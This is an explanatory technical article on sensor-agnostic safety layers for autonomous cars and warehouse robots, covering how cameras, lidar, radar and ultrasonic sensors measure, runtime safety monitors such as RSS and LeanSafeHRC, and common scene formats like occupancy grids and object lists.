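# Sensor-Agnostic Safety Layers in Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

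## Safety layers and the sensors they depend on

A safety layer is a component of an autonomous vehicle or robot that is separate from the main driving or task software. It checks that software's decisions and can brake, stop or restrict the machine. It relies on sensors for information about the surroundings, most often cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and ultrasonic sensors. A sensor's modality is the physical principle it uses to take measurements. A machine's sensor suite is its particular set of sensors, including their models, positions and settings.

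A safety layer is sensor-agnostic when its logic does not depend on which type or combination of sensors supplied its input. Such a layer should act on a description of the surroundings in an agreed format, with the description's errors stated.

### Two example machines

Two machines serve as examples throughout. One is a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead in its lane. Without braking, it would reach the vehicle in four seconds. Braking at 6 m/s², it takes 52 metres to stop. The other is a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 m/s towards a person who has stepped out from between the shelves. Braking gently, at 1 m/s², it stops in a little over a metre.

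A false alarm that halts a robot for a stray piece of cardboard delays it by a few seconds, but one that makes a car brake hard on a motorway may cause the kind of collision the safety layer is meant to prevent.

### How each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. It resolves direction finely but does not measure distance. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of vehicle perception, describes the two usual ways to estimate distance. With a single lens, a neural network infers depth from patterns it has learned in other images. With two lenses, software calculates depth from the shift between the left and right views, which shrinks as objects get farther away. Speed must also be inferred, from changes between frames. The camera is the only one of the four sensors that registers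 colour, so it is the only one that can read a traffic light.

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) gives the distance as *r* = *c*Δ*t*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and Δ*t* is the time between sending the pulse and receiving its reflection (the paper also corrects for the medium, which hardly matters in air). For the stopped vehicle at 100 metres, the round trip takes 667 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the result by 15 centimetres. The output is a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional positions with the strength of each reflection. The system has to infer what the points belong to from their shape. A pulsed lidar can only estimate speed by comparing successive readings, but a less common type with a continuous, frequency-modulated beam measures it directly.

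Radar sends out radio waves to measure an object's distance, direction and radial speed, which is how fast the object approaches or recedes. It is weakest at measuring direction. Srivastav and Mandal (2023), in *Radars for Autonomous Driving*, report that the angular resolution of vehicle radars is generally coarser than one degree, because only so many antennas fit in the housing. At 100 metres, one degree spans 1.7 metres, about half the width of a lane. The spinning lidar in their comparison resolves a tenth of a degree horizontally, or 17 centimetres at the same distance.

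Ultrasonic sensors time an echo as lidar does, but with sound, and they mostly work within a few metres. An object two metres away returns its echo after about 12 milliseconds. A single sensor measures distance but gives very little information about direction, which is why *A deep learning approach for direction of arrival estimation* (2022) uses an array of them. The speed of sound also depends on air temperature. If the warehouse robot works in a cold store at −20 °C while its software assumes 20 °C, sound travels about 7 per cent more slowly than the software assumes, and the robot places a person who is two metres away at 2.15 metres. A thermometer only partly helps, because the air along the sound's path may differ in temperature from the air at the sensor.

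### From a radio echo to the brakes

The car's radar shows how a measurement becomes an action. It transmits chirps, short signals whose frequency rises steadily. Take chirps that last 20 microseconds and climb by 10 MHz each microsecond. The echo from the stopped vehicle returns after 0.67 microseconds, and by then the outgoing signal has climbed 6.7 MHz above it. The radar mixes the two and obtains a tone at the difference, the beat frequency *f*<sub>b</sub>. Nissov and Alexis (2026), in *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation*, give the conversion to distance:

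*d* = *f*<sub>b</sub>*c* / 2*S*

where *S* is the slope of the chirp. Speed comes from comparing one chirp with the next. In 20 microseconds the car moves half a millimetre closer, far too little to show up in the beat frequency, but enough to shift the phase of a 4-millimetre wave by a quarter of a cycle. Their second formula, *v* = *λ*Δ*φ* / 4π*T*<sub>c</sub>, with wavelength *λ*, phase shift Δ*φ* and chirp duration *T*<sub>c</sub>, turns that quarter cycle into 25 m/s. Direction comes from the tiny delays with which the same echo reaches neighbouring antennas.

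The raw data are the digitised samples of these tones for every chirp and antenna. Fourier transforms convert them into a block of numbers giving echo strength at each combination of distance, speed and angle. Most of that block is noise, so the next step is detection. *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (2023) describes the usual filter, which has a constant false-alarm rate and keeps an echo only if it stands out sufficiently from its background. This filter can discard a real object early in the processing. A bus returns a strong echo spread over several distance cells, while a pedestrian returns a weak echo in a few cells, as Srivastav and Mandal note. Further software, often a neural network, groups the surviving points into objects.

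Radar-based systems have particular difficulty with stopped vehicles. Anything fixed to the ground approaches the radar only because the car itself is moving. *RaMOD* (2026), a method for picking moving objects out of raw radar data, uses this relation to suppress the static background. If the car is travelling at 25 m/s, a stationary vehicle straight ahead approaches at 25 m/s, and a sign gantry above the road approaches at nearly the same speed. Many radars measure height poorly or not at all, so they may not be able to tell the two apart. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that radar can detect stationary objects well, but that systems often ignore those detections to avoid braking for overhead structures, especially if the object has not been seen moving. It cites a Volvo manual that says the function it describes cannot detect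 slow or stationary vehicles.

Tracking links detections over time. The tracker predicts where each object should appear next, looks for a detection near that place and corrects its estimate. This smooths out noise and keeps track of an object through a frame in which the sensor missed it. Cameras and pulsed lidars also rely on tracking to measure an object's speed. However, tracking adds delay. A radar frame takes about a tenth of a second, during which the car travels 2.5 metres towards the object, so a tracker that waits for three consistent frames before accepting a new object lets the car travel 7.5 metres.

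Fusion combines data from several sensors. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a simple system in which a lidar detector and a camera detector each produce a set of obstacles, and a third module merges the two sets. Srivastav and Mandal call this late fusion. In early fusion, a single model learns from the data of several sensors together, before objects have been detected from any one of them. The order of the steps varies, and some systems perform fusion before tracking.

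Perception software outputs a description of the surroundings. Li and Ibanez-Guzman divide it into a physical description of each object (position, velocity, shape), a semantic description (its category) and a prediction of what it will do. For the car, the description might be "vehicle, 100 metres ahead, in this lane, stationary". Planning software uses the description to choose a path and a speed, and control software turns these into steering and brake pressure. The safety layer usually operates between the planner and the brakes.

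### Faults and insufficiencies

The chain can go wrong even when nothing is broken. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faults, which are defects in hardware, calibration or embedded software, from cases where a working sensor reaches its limits, as in fog or glare. These cases are insufficiencies, which ISO (2022) covers in a separate standard from the one for faults.

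An ageing laser diode and fog both shorten a lidar's range, so in either case the car registers the stopped vehicle too late. A self-test of the electronics may detect the weak diode but will not detect the fog. The cold-store robot has the same problem, since every component performs as built but the measured distance is wrong. Software has insufficiencies as well. Antonante and colleagues give the example of a neural network that runs without any error in code or hardware but misreads an image unlike those it was trained on.

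Insufficiencies also depend on the sensor modality. In the attenuation models that Srivastav and Mandal plot, fog strongly scatters the 905-nanometre light of a typical lidar but barely affects radar with a 4-millimetre wavelength. Both sensors hold up well in heavy rain in the same models. Fault counts from different papers may not measure the same thing, because Possenti et al. and Antonante et al. also use "fault" in a broad sense that includes insufficiencies.

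A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes an insufficiency. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on an open highway. Designers can keep a machine away from a known triggering condition by narrowing its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and light in which it is designed to operate. ISO includes the system's own sensing capabilities in this domain, so changing a sensor can change the domain.

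### What the safety layer does, and why it is small

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists other names for much the same component, including safety monitor, safety kernel and safety bag. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a recent version for cars. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the car's state over the next several steps. If any predicted state is unsafe, or would make the trip impossible to complete, the monitor replaces the command with a fallback that keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

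The safety layer is smaller and simpler than the software it checks because people have to be able to establish that it is correct. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains this using the idea of a trusted base, the part of a system on which safety depends. If the safety layer can always overrule the main software, and if its check is sufficient, a mistake elsewhere need not cause an accident, so developers can concentrate on proving the small part correct. The paper cites the Boeing 777 as a precedent. The aircraft flies on a complex controller while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design. The paper also cites seL4 to show how much work proof can take. Verifying this operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

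Proving software correct may well become easier, but nobody has a precise specification of what counts as a correct reading of a street scene, and perception software cannot be proved correct without one. The case for a separate safety layer has, if anything, grown stronger as robots come to run on large general-purpose neural networks. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) call for safety layers that engineers can verify independently and that the main model cannot bypass, in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*.

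Such proofs, along with test results and hazard analyses, go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Certification is the formal decision that a product meets stated requirements. An authority or independent assessor usually makes this decision, though under some laws the manufacturer certifies its own product.

### Where the safety layer gets its input

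A safety layer can react only to the input it receives, however simple its logic, and it can take that input from three places in the chain.

A safety layer can use the main system's description of the surroundings. This takes few extra resources and gives the layer the benefit of every sensor and the best available software, but the layer also inherits every mistake in that description. If the perception system discards a stopped vehicle as roadside clutter, the planner and the safety layer both treat the road as empty. Jackson and colleagues object that the whole perception system then belongs to the trusted base, including its large neural networks, even though the separate layer was supposed to remove the need to trust them.

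A separate perception channel, with simpler software and perhaps its own sensors, avoids some of that dependence. Jackson and colleagues doubt that such a channel can be simple enough to verify and still good enough for a car. They give snow as an example. Suppose a monitor brakes when a fixed share of lidar points is too close. If that share is low, snowflakes will stop the car, but if it is high, the monitor will miss a motorcycle, which covers only a small part of the view. Software that tells snow from motorcycles would solve this, but it would add the complexity the channel was meant to avoid. Their objection is weaker for the warehouse robot, which meets no snow and can tolerate unnecessary stops.

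The layer can also read raw or nearly raw sensor data. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses, without identifying the obstacle. This rule works poorly for a car. They point out that an emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow a little for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish the two. Raw camera pixels are even less suitable because they contain no distance to compare. Jackson and colleagues take an intermediate approach in which the main software selects raw lidar points as evidence and the monitor checks them.

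A safety layer that uses raw sensor data is tied to that sensor, because beat frequencies, pulse flight times and pixel grids have no common form to which a single rule could apply. A sensor-agnostic layer must therefore take its input after perception has turned the signals into positions, sizes and speeds. This input can come from the main description or from a separate channel.

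## The argument for hiding the sensor type

A safety layer that works from a finished description of the surroundings gives up direct access to the signals. The argument for accepting that loss has four premises:

1. Danger depends on positions, speeds and braking, not on pixels or echoes.
2. Engineers can verify a safety layer thoroughly only if it is small.
3. Sensor hardware changes faster than safety rules.
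4. Several different sensor suites can supply the facts that the rules need.

The conclusion is that engineers should write and verify the rules once, for a common description, and let each sensor suite fill in that description in its own way.

### Who holds the principle

The best-known rules of this kind for cars are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for keeping safe distances in traffic. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted minimum requirements that every self-driving car must satisfy and a way to verify them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) calls RSS a "technology neutral" model of the unwritten rules of driving. Weast wrote for Intel, which then owned Mobileye, the company where the three developed RSS, so the two works are not independent endorsements.

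Kim and colleagues arrive at a similar design because they distrust the foundation model that runs the robot, whatever sensors it uses. They want the safety layer to share no parameters or training objectives with that model. The layer should read explicit outputs, such as candidate trajectories and control commands, and should not read the model's internal vectors unless the model is designed to expose them. They also want modules with clear interfaces, so that engineers can reuse them on other robots.

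The most literal version of this argument is in *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026), which describes a monitor for robots that work beside people and lists "platform independence" among its design principles. The monitor receives measurements through "a generic runtime-state interface" and takes its safety thresholds from a separate configuration, so the same monitor can serve different robots.

### Fusion, drivers and learned representations

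Three other techniques also put some distance between software and sensors, and people easily confuse them with a sensor-agnostic safety layer.

Sensor fusion happens before the safety layer receives any data, and the fusion software needs detailed information about its sensors. A safety layer can be sensor-agnostic without fusion, even on a robot with a single lidar. Fusion also doesn't guarantee a sensor-agnostic safety layer, since a car with elaborate fusion can still have one that reads raw lidar points.

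A hardware driver hides a device's make and data format. In June 2026, NVIDIA described a similar "sensor abstraction layer" in Halos OS, a software platform for robotaxis. The layer separates the driving software from the individual hardware drivers, so a team can swap a sensor without changing code throughout the application. For robots, NVIDIA offers a connection protocol that "supports any sensor or actuator type". Both standardise how data travel, so a rule that uses radar data received through them is still specific to radar.

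Halos OS also contains a safety layer in the sense used here. NVIDIA describes deterministic, rule-based functions, such as automatic emergency braking, that act as guardrails around AI driving models. But NVIDIA's promise about swapping sensors concerns the software connections, and does not imply that emergency braking is equally safe with the new sensor.

Learned representations are the hardest of the three to tell apart from the principle, because their developers use almost the same words. In *Towards Sensor Data Abstraction of Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Reichert, Lang and colleagues (2021) define sensor data abstraction as a learned mapping from one or more sensors to a unified form that neural networks can take as input. They worry that networks learn the quirks of the sensors they were trained on. In one case they cite, a network that had to work out how patches of an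 image fitted together seems to have used the colour fringes that the camera lens left towards the edges. A network that relies on such cues may fail with a different lens. A shared representation, trained on many sensor suites, would let developers move perception software from one vehicle to another.

The result is usually a latent space, which represents the scene as long lists of numbers that a person cannot interpret individually. An engineer cannot write "stop if the distance is below two metres" for such a list, because it has no entry for distance. Some researchers have since built safety checks on learned models of this kind, and Kim and colleagues cite several from 2025. These checks can cover hazards that are hard to put into a formula, but a small set of readable rules needs named quantities. An older idea, the "abstract sensor", comes closer to providing them. Reichert and colleagues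 trace the term to 1991 work by Kirman, Basye and Dean, whose module turned sensor readings into observations that people could interpret. Research on "logical sensors" had proposed something similar in 1983.

### Danger depends on positions and speeds

The RSS rule for following another vehicle shows how far physics alone can go. It gives the smallest safe gap as

*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² / 2*b*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*b*<sub>f</sub>

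where *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, *ρ* is the rear vehicle's response time, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, *b*<sub>r</sub> is the braking it can be relied on to apply, and *b*<sub>f</sub> is the hardest braking to expect from the vehicle in front. If the result is negative, any gap will do.

The example car is assumed to have a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s². At 25 m/s, its smallest safe gap to a stationary vehicle is 69 metres. The vehicle ahead is 100 metres away, so the car can travel another 31 metres before it must brake. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the car uses a camera or a radar, and the answer would be the same for a human driver with the same response time.

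The weakness is that the safety layer has only estimates of positions and speeds. Van Dolderen, in work at Delft University of Technology, says that guarantees have to hold for the true state, although the machine knows only an uncertain estimate of it. Luca Carlone of MIT made the same point about vehicle control to the magazine Nautilus, saying of perception results that "there's no guarantee that those results are correct". Weast accepts that RSS needs accurate positions and velocities, and the safety layer never applies the rule to a vehicle that the perception software has discarded.

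The sensor also affects the smallest safe gap through the response time. A tracker that waits for three radar frames adds 0.3 seconds, which raises the response time from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds and the gap from 69 to almost 80 metres. With a faster sensor, the same formula would give a smaller gap.

A partial answer is to send the errors along with the estimates. Kim and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot picking up an object in poor light. If the safety layer receives only a confidence score, it can do little except go or stop. They propose sending it an ellipsoid that shows how far the object's estimated position may be off in each direction. The robot might then keep an extra 8 centimetres of clearance along the ellipsoid's long axis and only 2 along the short one.

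An ellipsoid of this kind can hide the sensor type but still represent the sensor's weakness. A radar that measures angle poorly would produce one stretched sideways, and a two-lens camera that measures distance poorly would produce one stretched along the line of sight. The rule can use either shape without knowing which sensor made it. But an object that perception misses altogether has no ellipsoid, and widening every margin can make the robot too cautious. Van Dolderen notes that overcautious safety filters can leave a robot stuck in a narrow passage even when a safe path exists. This would happen regularly to a robot that works between shelves.

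### Small enough to verify

A small safety layer can greatly reduce the amount of code engineers have to trust. Jackson and colleagues built a monitor that checks lidar evidence selected by the main software. It took 32 lines of code, which the team could prove correct by hand, while the controller it checks took 2,162. This comparison somewhat overstates the monitor's advantage, since all but 98 of the controller's lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries, but engineers would otherwise have to trust those libraries too.

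LeanSafeHRC takes this further by using Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The proofs apply directly to the code that makes the decisions, so nobody has to show separately that a program matches its verified design. In each cycle the monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force between them, whether a person is present, whether there is an emergency signal, and the robot's operating mode. The configuration adds a warning distance, a stop distance, and limits on speed and force.

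The monitor first uses the distance to rate the situation as safe, warning or danger. The other readings can raise this rating but never lower it. Excessive speed raises it to at least warning, excessive force to at least danger, and an emergency signal to emergency. The monitor then looks up the actions the policy permits at that rating and chooses the mildest. The robot continues when the rating is safe, slows down at warning, makes a protective stop at danger and an emergency stop at emergency.

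Rashid proves three main theorems, which hold for every configuration and every set of readings:

- The monitor's action is always one that the policy permits for the current rating.
- The robot continues unrestricted only if the rating is safe.
- No permitted action is milder than the one the monitor chooses.

The theorems rule out a class of programming mistakes for all inputs, which testing could not do. They are modest, though, because all three follow quite directly from a table that pairs four ratings with four actions. In the second theorem, "safe" means the rating that the monitor has computed, which may differ from the real situation. The theorems also hold for every configuration, including foolish ones. If the stop distance were set to zero, the robot could be a few centimetres from a person without making a protective stop for proximity, and all three theorems would still be true.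 Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever installs the monitor.

The proofs make a larger assumption about the inputs. They don't cover how readings are obtained from physical sensors, and the state has no field for the error or age of a distance. If the ultrasonic sensor on the cold-store robot places a person at 2.15 metres when the true distance is 2 metres, and the stop distance is 2.1 metres, the monitor gives a warning rating and only slows the robot when it should stop it. Every theorem still holds in this case. Rashid has run the monitor on seven constructed situations, but not yet on a physical robot or live sensor data.

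The main objection to relying on small safety layers is that the difficult part has moved into perception, where it is as difficult as before. Jackson and colleagues think perception is more complicated and error-prone than control in an autonomous car, so the software is more likely to miss an obstacle than to miscalculate a stopping distance. They think RSS can prevent collisions without needless interventions because it uses the car's full perception system, but that this also makes RSS unlikely to be verifiable as a whole. The same applies to any sensor-agnostic layer fed by the main perception system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) instead makes its safety layer verifiable by tying it to a single lidar-based detector whose limits its designers can calculate.

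Moving the complexity can still be worthwhile. In the conference keynote *The Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) Formal Model toward Safety Guarantees*, Shashua proposed separating planning errors from the part of safety that depends on data. Formal rules would deal with bad decisions, and developers could use their test data to look for perception errors. This division is sensible as long as nobody presents the proof of the rules as proof that the car is safe. The proof covers only planning, which is the easier part because perception causes more of the trouble.

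### Hardware changes faster than rules

Reichert and colleagues observed in 2021 that competition kept producing new sensor suites and that the industry had not agreed on a best one. But the physics of stopping distances stays the same. If the safety rules refer to a particular lidar, changing suppliers means rewriting the rules and verifying them again.

The formulas may work for different sensors, but their settings often have to change with the sensor. The Supervisor, a commercial safety layer from 3Laws Robotics, adjusts a robot's path to avoid obstacles and stops the robot if necessary. According to a tutorial for Nav2, an open-source navigation system for robots, the Supervisor accepts data from flat-scanning lidars, three-dimensional lidars and depth cameras, or a list of obstacles located by other software. The user must still enter each sensor's number of rays, angles, range and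 update rate.

The setting for readings without a range directly affects safety. For cheap lidars, the tutorial, which 3Laws sponsored, recommends treating these readings as infinitely far away. That makes sense in a large hall, where many beams hit nothing within range. But a beam can also fail to return from glass or a very dark surface, and the robot would then treat the obstacle as open floor. Whether a missing reading means empty space depends on the sensor, so the setting needs rechecking whenever the sensor changes.

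*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives another example, an autonomous racing car whose safety layer slows or stops it if a sensor drops out or the speed measurements disagree. The developers set the layer's thresholds and timing to suit the sensors. This is weaker evidence against the principle, because the layer's sole purpose is to monitor the car's estimates of its own position and motion. But the example suggests that even a machine with sensor-agnostic driving rules needs some hardware-specific monitoring.

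The rules are also less stable than the premise implies. Weast wants RSS parameters to reflect local driving habits, so they may differ between countries. Kim and colleagues expect the safety requirements for home robots to keep changing. In one of their examples, a robot carrying a hot pan keeps a metre away from a child who comes in, though 0.3 metres would be enough if a collision were the only danger. The premise is most convincing for basic collision avoidance and much less so for rules about appropriate behaviour around people.

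### Different sensors, the same facts

The hot-pan rule also requires knowing that the pan is hot, which many sensors cannot detect. Whether several sensor suites can supply the necessary facts therefore depends on the rules.

For basic driving, the best support for hiding the sensor type comes from designs in which either of two sensor sets can do the job alone. Weast proposes combining a subsystem that can drive safely on cameras alone with another that can do so on radar and lidar. Mobileye describes its platform as two independent subsystems and says that it can validate each with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. If both can drive safely, both must supply adequate positions and speeds. However, this is a company's account of its own product, and it covers two carefully developed sensor suites, so it gives little reason to expect the same of an arbitrary third one.

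Reichert and colleagues doubt that every combination of sensors will produce the same model of the environment, because sensors complement one another. They leave open how far developers can change sensor positions and combinations before the model changes.

Even a single number can mean different things depending on the sensor. Suppose the warehouse robot's safety layer takes the distance to the nearest obstacle as input. A lidar that scans one horizontal plane near the floor detects a person's shins but not a load that sticks out from a shelf at chest height. A depth camera with a suitable view can detect both. Either sensor can fill in the field, but the safety layer has no information about which obstacles that sensor would miss. Other fields may have to stay empty because the sensors cannot supply them. Neither the lidar nor the depth camera measures the contact force that LeanSafeHRC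 takes as input, and a car without a camera cannot report the colour of a traffic light.

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that engineers can write the rules and verify their logic once. For each sensor suite, they still have to choose the thresholds and response times, decide what a missing reading means, and show that the suite can fill in every field accurately enough. They can make explicit only as much of this work as the common description can represent.

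## Object lists, occupancy grids and other common formats

A description of the surroundings that leaves out the sensor type can take four forms, listed here roughly from most to least detailed: a set of points, an occupancy grid, an object list, and a bare verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The order is rough because a grid can record that a place is empty, which a plain set of points cannot.

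### Point sets

A point set lists the positions at which a sensor detected a surface. A lidar's point cloud is one example, and radars and stereo cameras can also supply point sets. The points are not yet grouped into objects, but a simple safety rule can work without that step, by counting the points in a zone ahead of the machine and stopping the machine if the count reaches a threshold.

Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* describes a safety layer of this kind for robots. The monitor takes the speed command from the planning software and passes on either that command or a slower one. It accepts flat laser scans, three-dimensional point clouds, single distances from infrared or ultrasonic sensors, polygons, and costmaps, which are Nav2's grid maps. The user draws zones around the robot and chooses what each one triggers: a stop, a proportional slowdown, a speed limit, or a minimum time to collision.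 By default, the monitor stops the robot when four points fall inside a stop zone or when a source sends no new data for two seconds. Nav2 offers the monitor to users who lack safety-rated sensors and controllers, but it provides no hard real-time safety certification.

The monitor receives very little information about its sources. For a point cloud, the user can set a range of heights, a minimum distance and a timeout, but not a modality or a measurement error. This makes the monitor almost completely sensor-agnostic, but its four-point threshold is easier to reach with some sensors than with others. Suppose a person stands side-on two metres from the warehouse robot, so that only one leg, 10 centimetres wide, is visible. A lidar with beams a quarter of a degree apart puts at least 11 points on the leg. One with beams a full degree apart puts only two or three there, too few to trigger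 a stop. An ultrasonic sensor supplies a single distance, which the monitor spreads along an arc, by default at one point per degree. One echo from a sensor with a 30-degree beam therefore becomes about 30 points.

Some other defaults also need attention. The monitor ignores anything in a point cloud higher than half a metre, so a load sticking out from a shelf at chest height would not stop the robot even if a depth camera detected it. If a sensor stops sending data, the robot travels three metres before the two-second timeout, well over twice its braking distance. Nav2's sample configuration shortens the timeout to 0.2 seconds for the laser scanner but allows the depth camera five seconds, in which the robot travels 7.5 metres. The timeout also only checks that data arrive. If a dirty lens makes the camera deliver empty point clouds on schedule, the robot keeps driving as if the floor were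 clear.

### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides space into cells and gives each one a probability of being occupied. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* traces the idea to a cheap sonar rangefinder that Polaroid had developed for focusing cameras. The rangefinder detected obstacles well, but its beam was 30 degrees wide, so an echo from two metres away could have come from anywhere on an arc about a metre long.

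The university's robotics researchers responded by mapping locations instead of objects. Each echo slightly raised the evidence for an obstacle along the arc and strongly lowered it in the wedge between the arc and the sensor. Echoes from other positions then lowered the evidence along the parts of the arc that held no obstacle. Using this method, a robot with a ring of 24 sonars crossed the laboratory safely, taking readings every 1.5 metres. The team also combined sonar with a simple stereo camera in one grid, which showed features that neither sensor had picked up well alone.

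Elfes (1989), in *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation*, set out the method in terms of probability. Each sensor has a model of how its readings relate to true distances. From this model, software works out how likely a reading *r* would be if a cell were occupied and if it were empty, and updates the cell with Bayes' theorem. The calculation is simplest in log-odds, *l* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the cell is occupied:

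*l*<sub>new</sub> = *l*<sub>old</sub> + ln[*P*(*r* | occupied) / *P*(*r* | empty)]

A cell that no sensor has observed starts with an occupancy probability of *p* = 0.5, which is a log-odds value of *l* = 0. Evidence for an obstacle adds to *l* and evidence for empty space subtracts from it. Any sensor with a sensor model can contribute to the same grid, in any order.

Suppose the warehouse robot is two metres from a closed glass door. Its sonar receives an echo from the glass, but the echo could have come from anywhere on the arc, so it is only 1.5 times as likely if this cell is occupied as if it is empty. That adds 0.41 to the log-odds and raises the probability to 0.60. The lidar's light passes through the glass and returns from the wall behind it. According to the lidar's model, this reading is nine times as likely if the cell is empty, so the update subtracts 2.20. The log-odds total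 −1.79, a probability of 0.14, and the grid shows the door as probably open floor.

More readings make this worse. After ten such pairs, the odds that the cell is empty are about 60 million to one. The formula treats each reading as independent evidence, although the lidar repeats the same error every time its light passes through the glass. A lidar model that allowed for glass might use a ratio of 1.2 instead of nine, and the first pair of readings would then give the cell a 0.56 probability of being occupied. But the lidar would also need far more readings to establish that a patch of floor was clear.

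The safety layer therefore doesn't need to know about the sensors, but only because somebody has modelled each of them carefully. The combined grid also loses any record of their disagreement, so the safety layer receives 0.14 with no sign that the sonar found an obstacle. If the two readings had been equally strong, the cell would have returned to 0.5, the same value as a cell that no sensor had observed. Elfes describes keeping a separate grid for each sensor and combining them later. A cautious safety layer could then use the higher of the two probabilities in each cell, which would keep the glass door on the map along with every false obstacle from either sensor.

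### Object lists

An object list gives each object's position, size and velocity, and usually a class such as "pedestrian". It is much more compact than a grid. With 20-centimetre cells, a strip of road 100 metres long and 20 metres wide takes 50,000 cells, while the same strip might contain a dozen objects. However, perception software must first decide which measurements belong to the same object.

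The international standard for such lists in cars is ISO 23150. It covers the link from the sensors to the fusion software, so a safety layer that comes after fusion would be using the format for another purpose. ISO (2023) calls the signals in its object lists "basically sensor technology independent", although it allows sensor-specific additions. The standard also covers less processed outputs, such as single detections, but with a separate format for each sensor technology.

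AUTOSAR's *Specification of Sensor Interfaces* (2024) turns the standard's 2021 edition into data types for vehicle software. AUTOSAR is a partnership of car makers and their suppliers. The table gives the main fields for an object that could move, with invented values for the stopped vehicle ahead of the example car.

| Field | Example | Optional? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence probability | 97% | No |
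| Age of the track | 0.6 seconds | No |
| Measurement status | measured, not predicted | No |
| Position and its error | 100 m ahead, ± 0.5 m | No |
| Velocity | 0 m/s | No |
| Velocity error | ± 0.3 m/s | Yes |
| Class and confidence | van, 80% | No |
| Bounding box | 5 m × 2 m | Yes |
| Road level | same level as the car | Yes |

The existence probability is the estimated chance that the object is real. A safety layer that brakes for anything above 20 per cent will brake for many objects that do not exist, but raising the threshold to 90 per cent will make it miss real ones. If the perception software drops everything below 50 per cent before sending the list, the safety layer cannot use a lower threshold.

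A safety layer that uses an optional field needs a rule for when the field is blank. Road level, for example, would distinguish a stopped vehicle from an overhead sign gantry, but a radar that cannot measure height has to leave it blank. AUTOSAR also has optional fields for radar cross-section, lidar reflectivity and the change in an object's size in a camera image, but a safety layer that relies on any of these is no longer sensor-agnostic. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), a later edition than the one AUTOSAR follows, makes errors easier to describe by adding covariances, which record how errors in different directions are correlated. With them, an error ellipsoid can tilt to follow the line of sight to an object off to one side.

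Information about sensor health travels separately from the objects, so a safety layer that reads only the object list receives the same empty list from a clear road and from a sensor covered in mud. In AUTOSAR's version, a sensor reports how badly each segment of its field of view is blocked and possible reasons, such as rain, snow or dirt on its surface. It can also report a defect, such as a calibration error, and whether it still works with limited performance. Another optional field gives the range at which it can detect each type of object. This field is particularly useful because it describes a sensor's weakness without naming the sensor. If the range for pedestrians falls to 40 metres, the safety layer can slow the car whether the cause is a camera in the dark or a lidar in fog.

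The Open Simulation Interface carries similar data in virtual driving tests. ASAM (2024), the standards body that publishes it, says it began as a format compliant with ISO 23150. Open Simulation Interface's *osi3::DetectedItemHeader Struct Reference* lists an existence probability, an age, a measured-or-predicted status and the physical sensors that detected the item. A sensor-agnostic rule could still use the number of those sensors, which the documentation suggests as a check on the existence probability. ASAM's *osi3::SensorDetectionHeader Struct Reference* (2022) has values for the state of the sensor's data as a whole, including reduced availability and blindness.

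### Bare verdicts

In the simplest format, each sensor channel independently determines whether the situation is dangerous and outputs only that result. Almost any device can do this, including a bumper switch, and the layer that receives the results can use very simple logic, such as a majority vote.

A format in which each channel reports only a verdict, safe or dangerous, is simple because the safety rule is applied inside each channel. To report that a car 69 metres from a stopped vehicle is in danger, a channel needs the car's speed, braking and response time. If the assumed braking changes, engineers have to update and check every channel again, which a sensor-agnostic layer was supposed to make unnecessary. A verdict also contains no distance, so the layer cannot choose between slowing down and stopping. The format needs a third value, "cannot tell", or a blind channel will have to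 report danger or safety without evidence. It works best for a machine with one safe response, such as a robot arm that cuts its power when anyone enters its enclosure.

### Space that no sensor has observed

The formats differ most in places that the sensors cannot reach. Suppose the example car is now in town, about to pass a parked van at 50 km/h with 1.5 metres to spare. Someone may be standing just in front of the van, hidden from every sensor on the car. In a grid, the cells there stay at 0.5. An object list contains only the van, as it would if the sensors had found that space empty.

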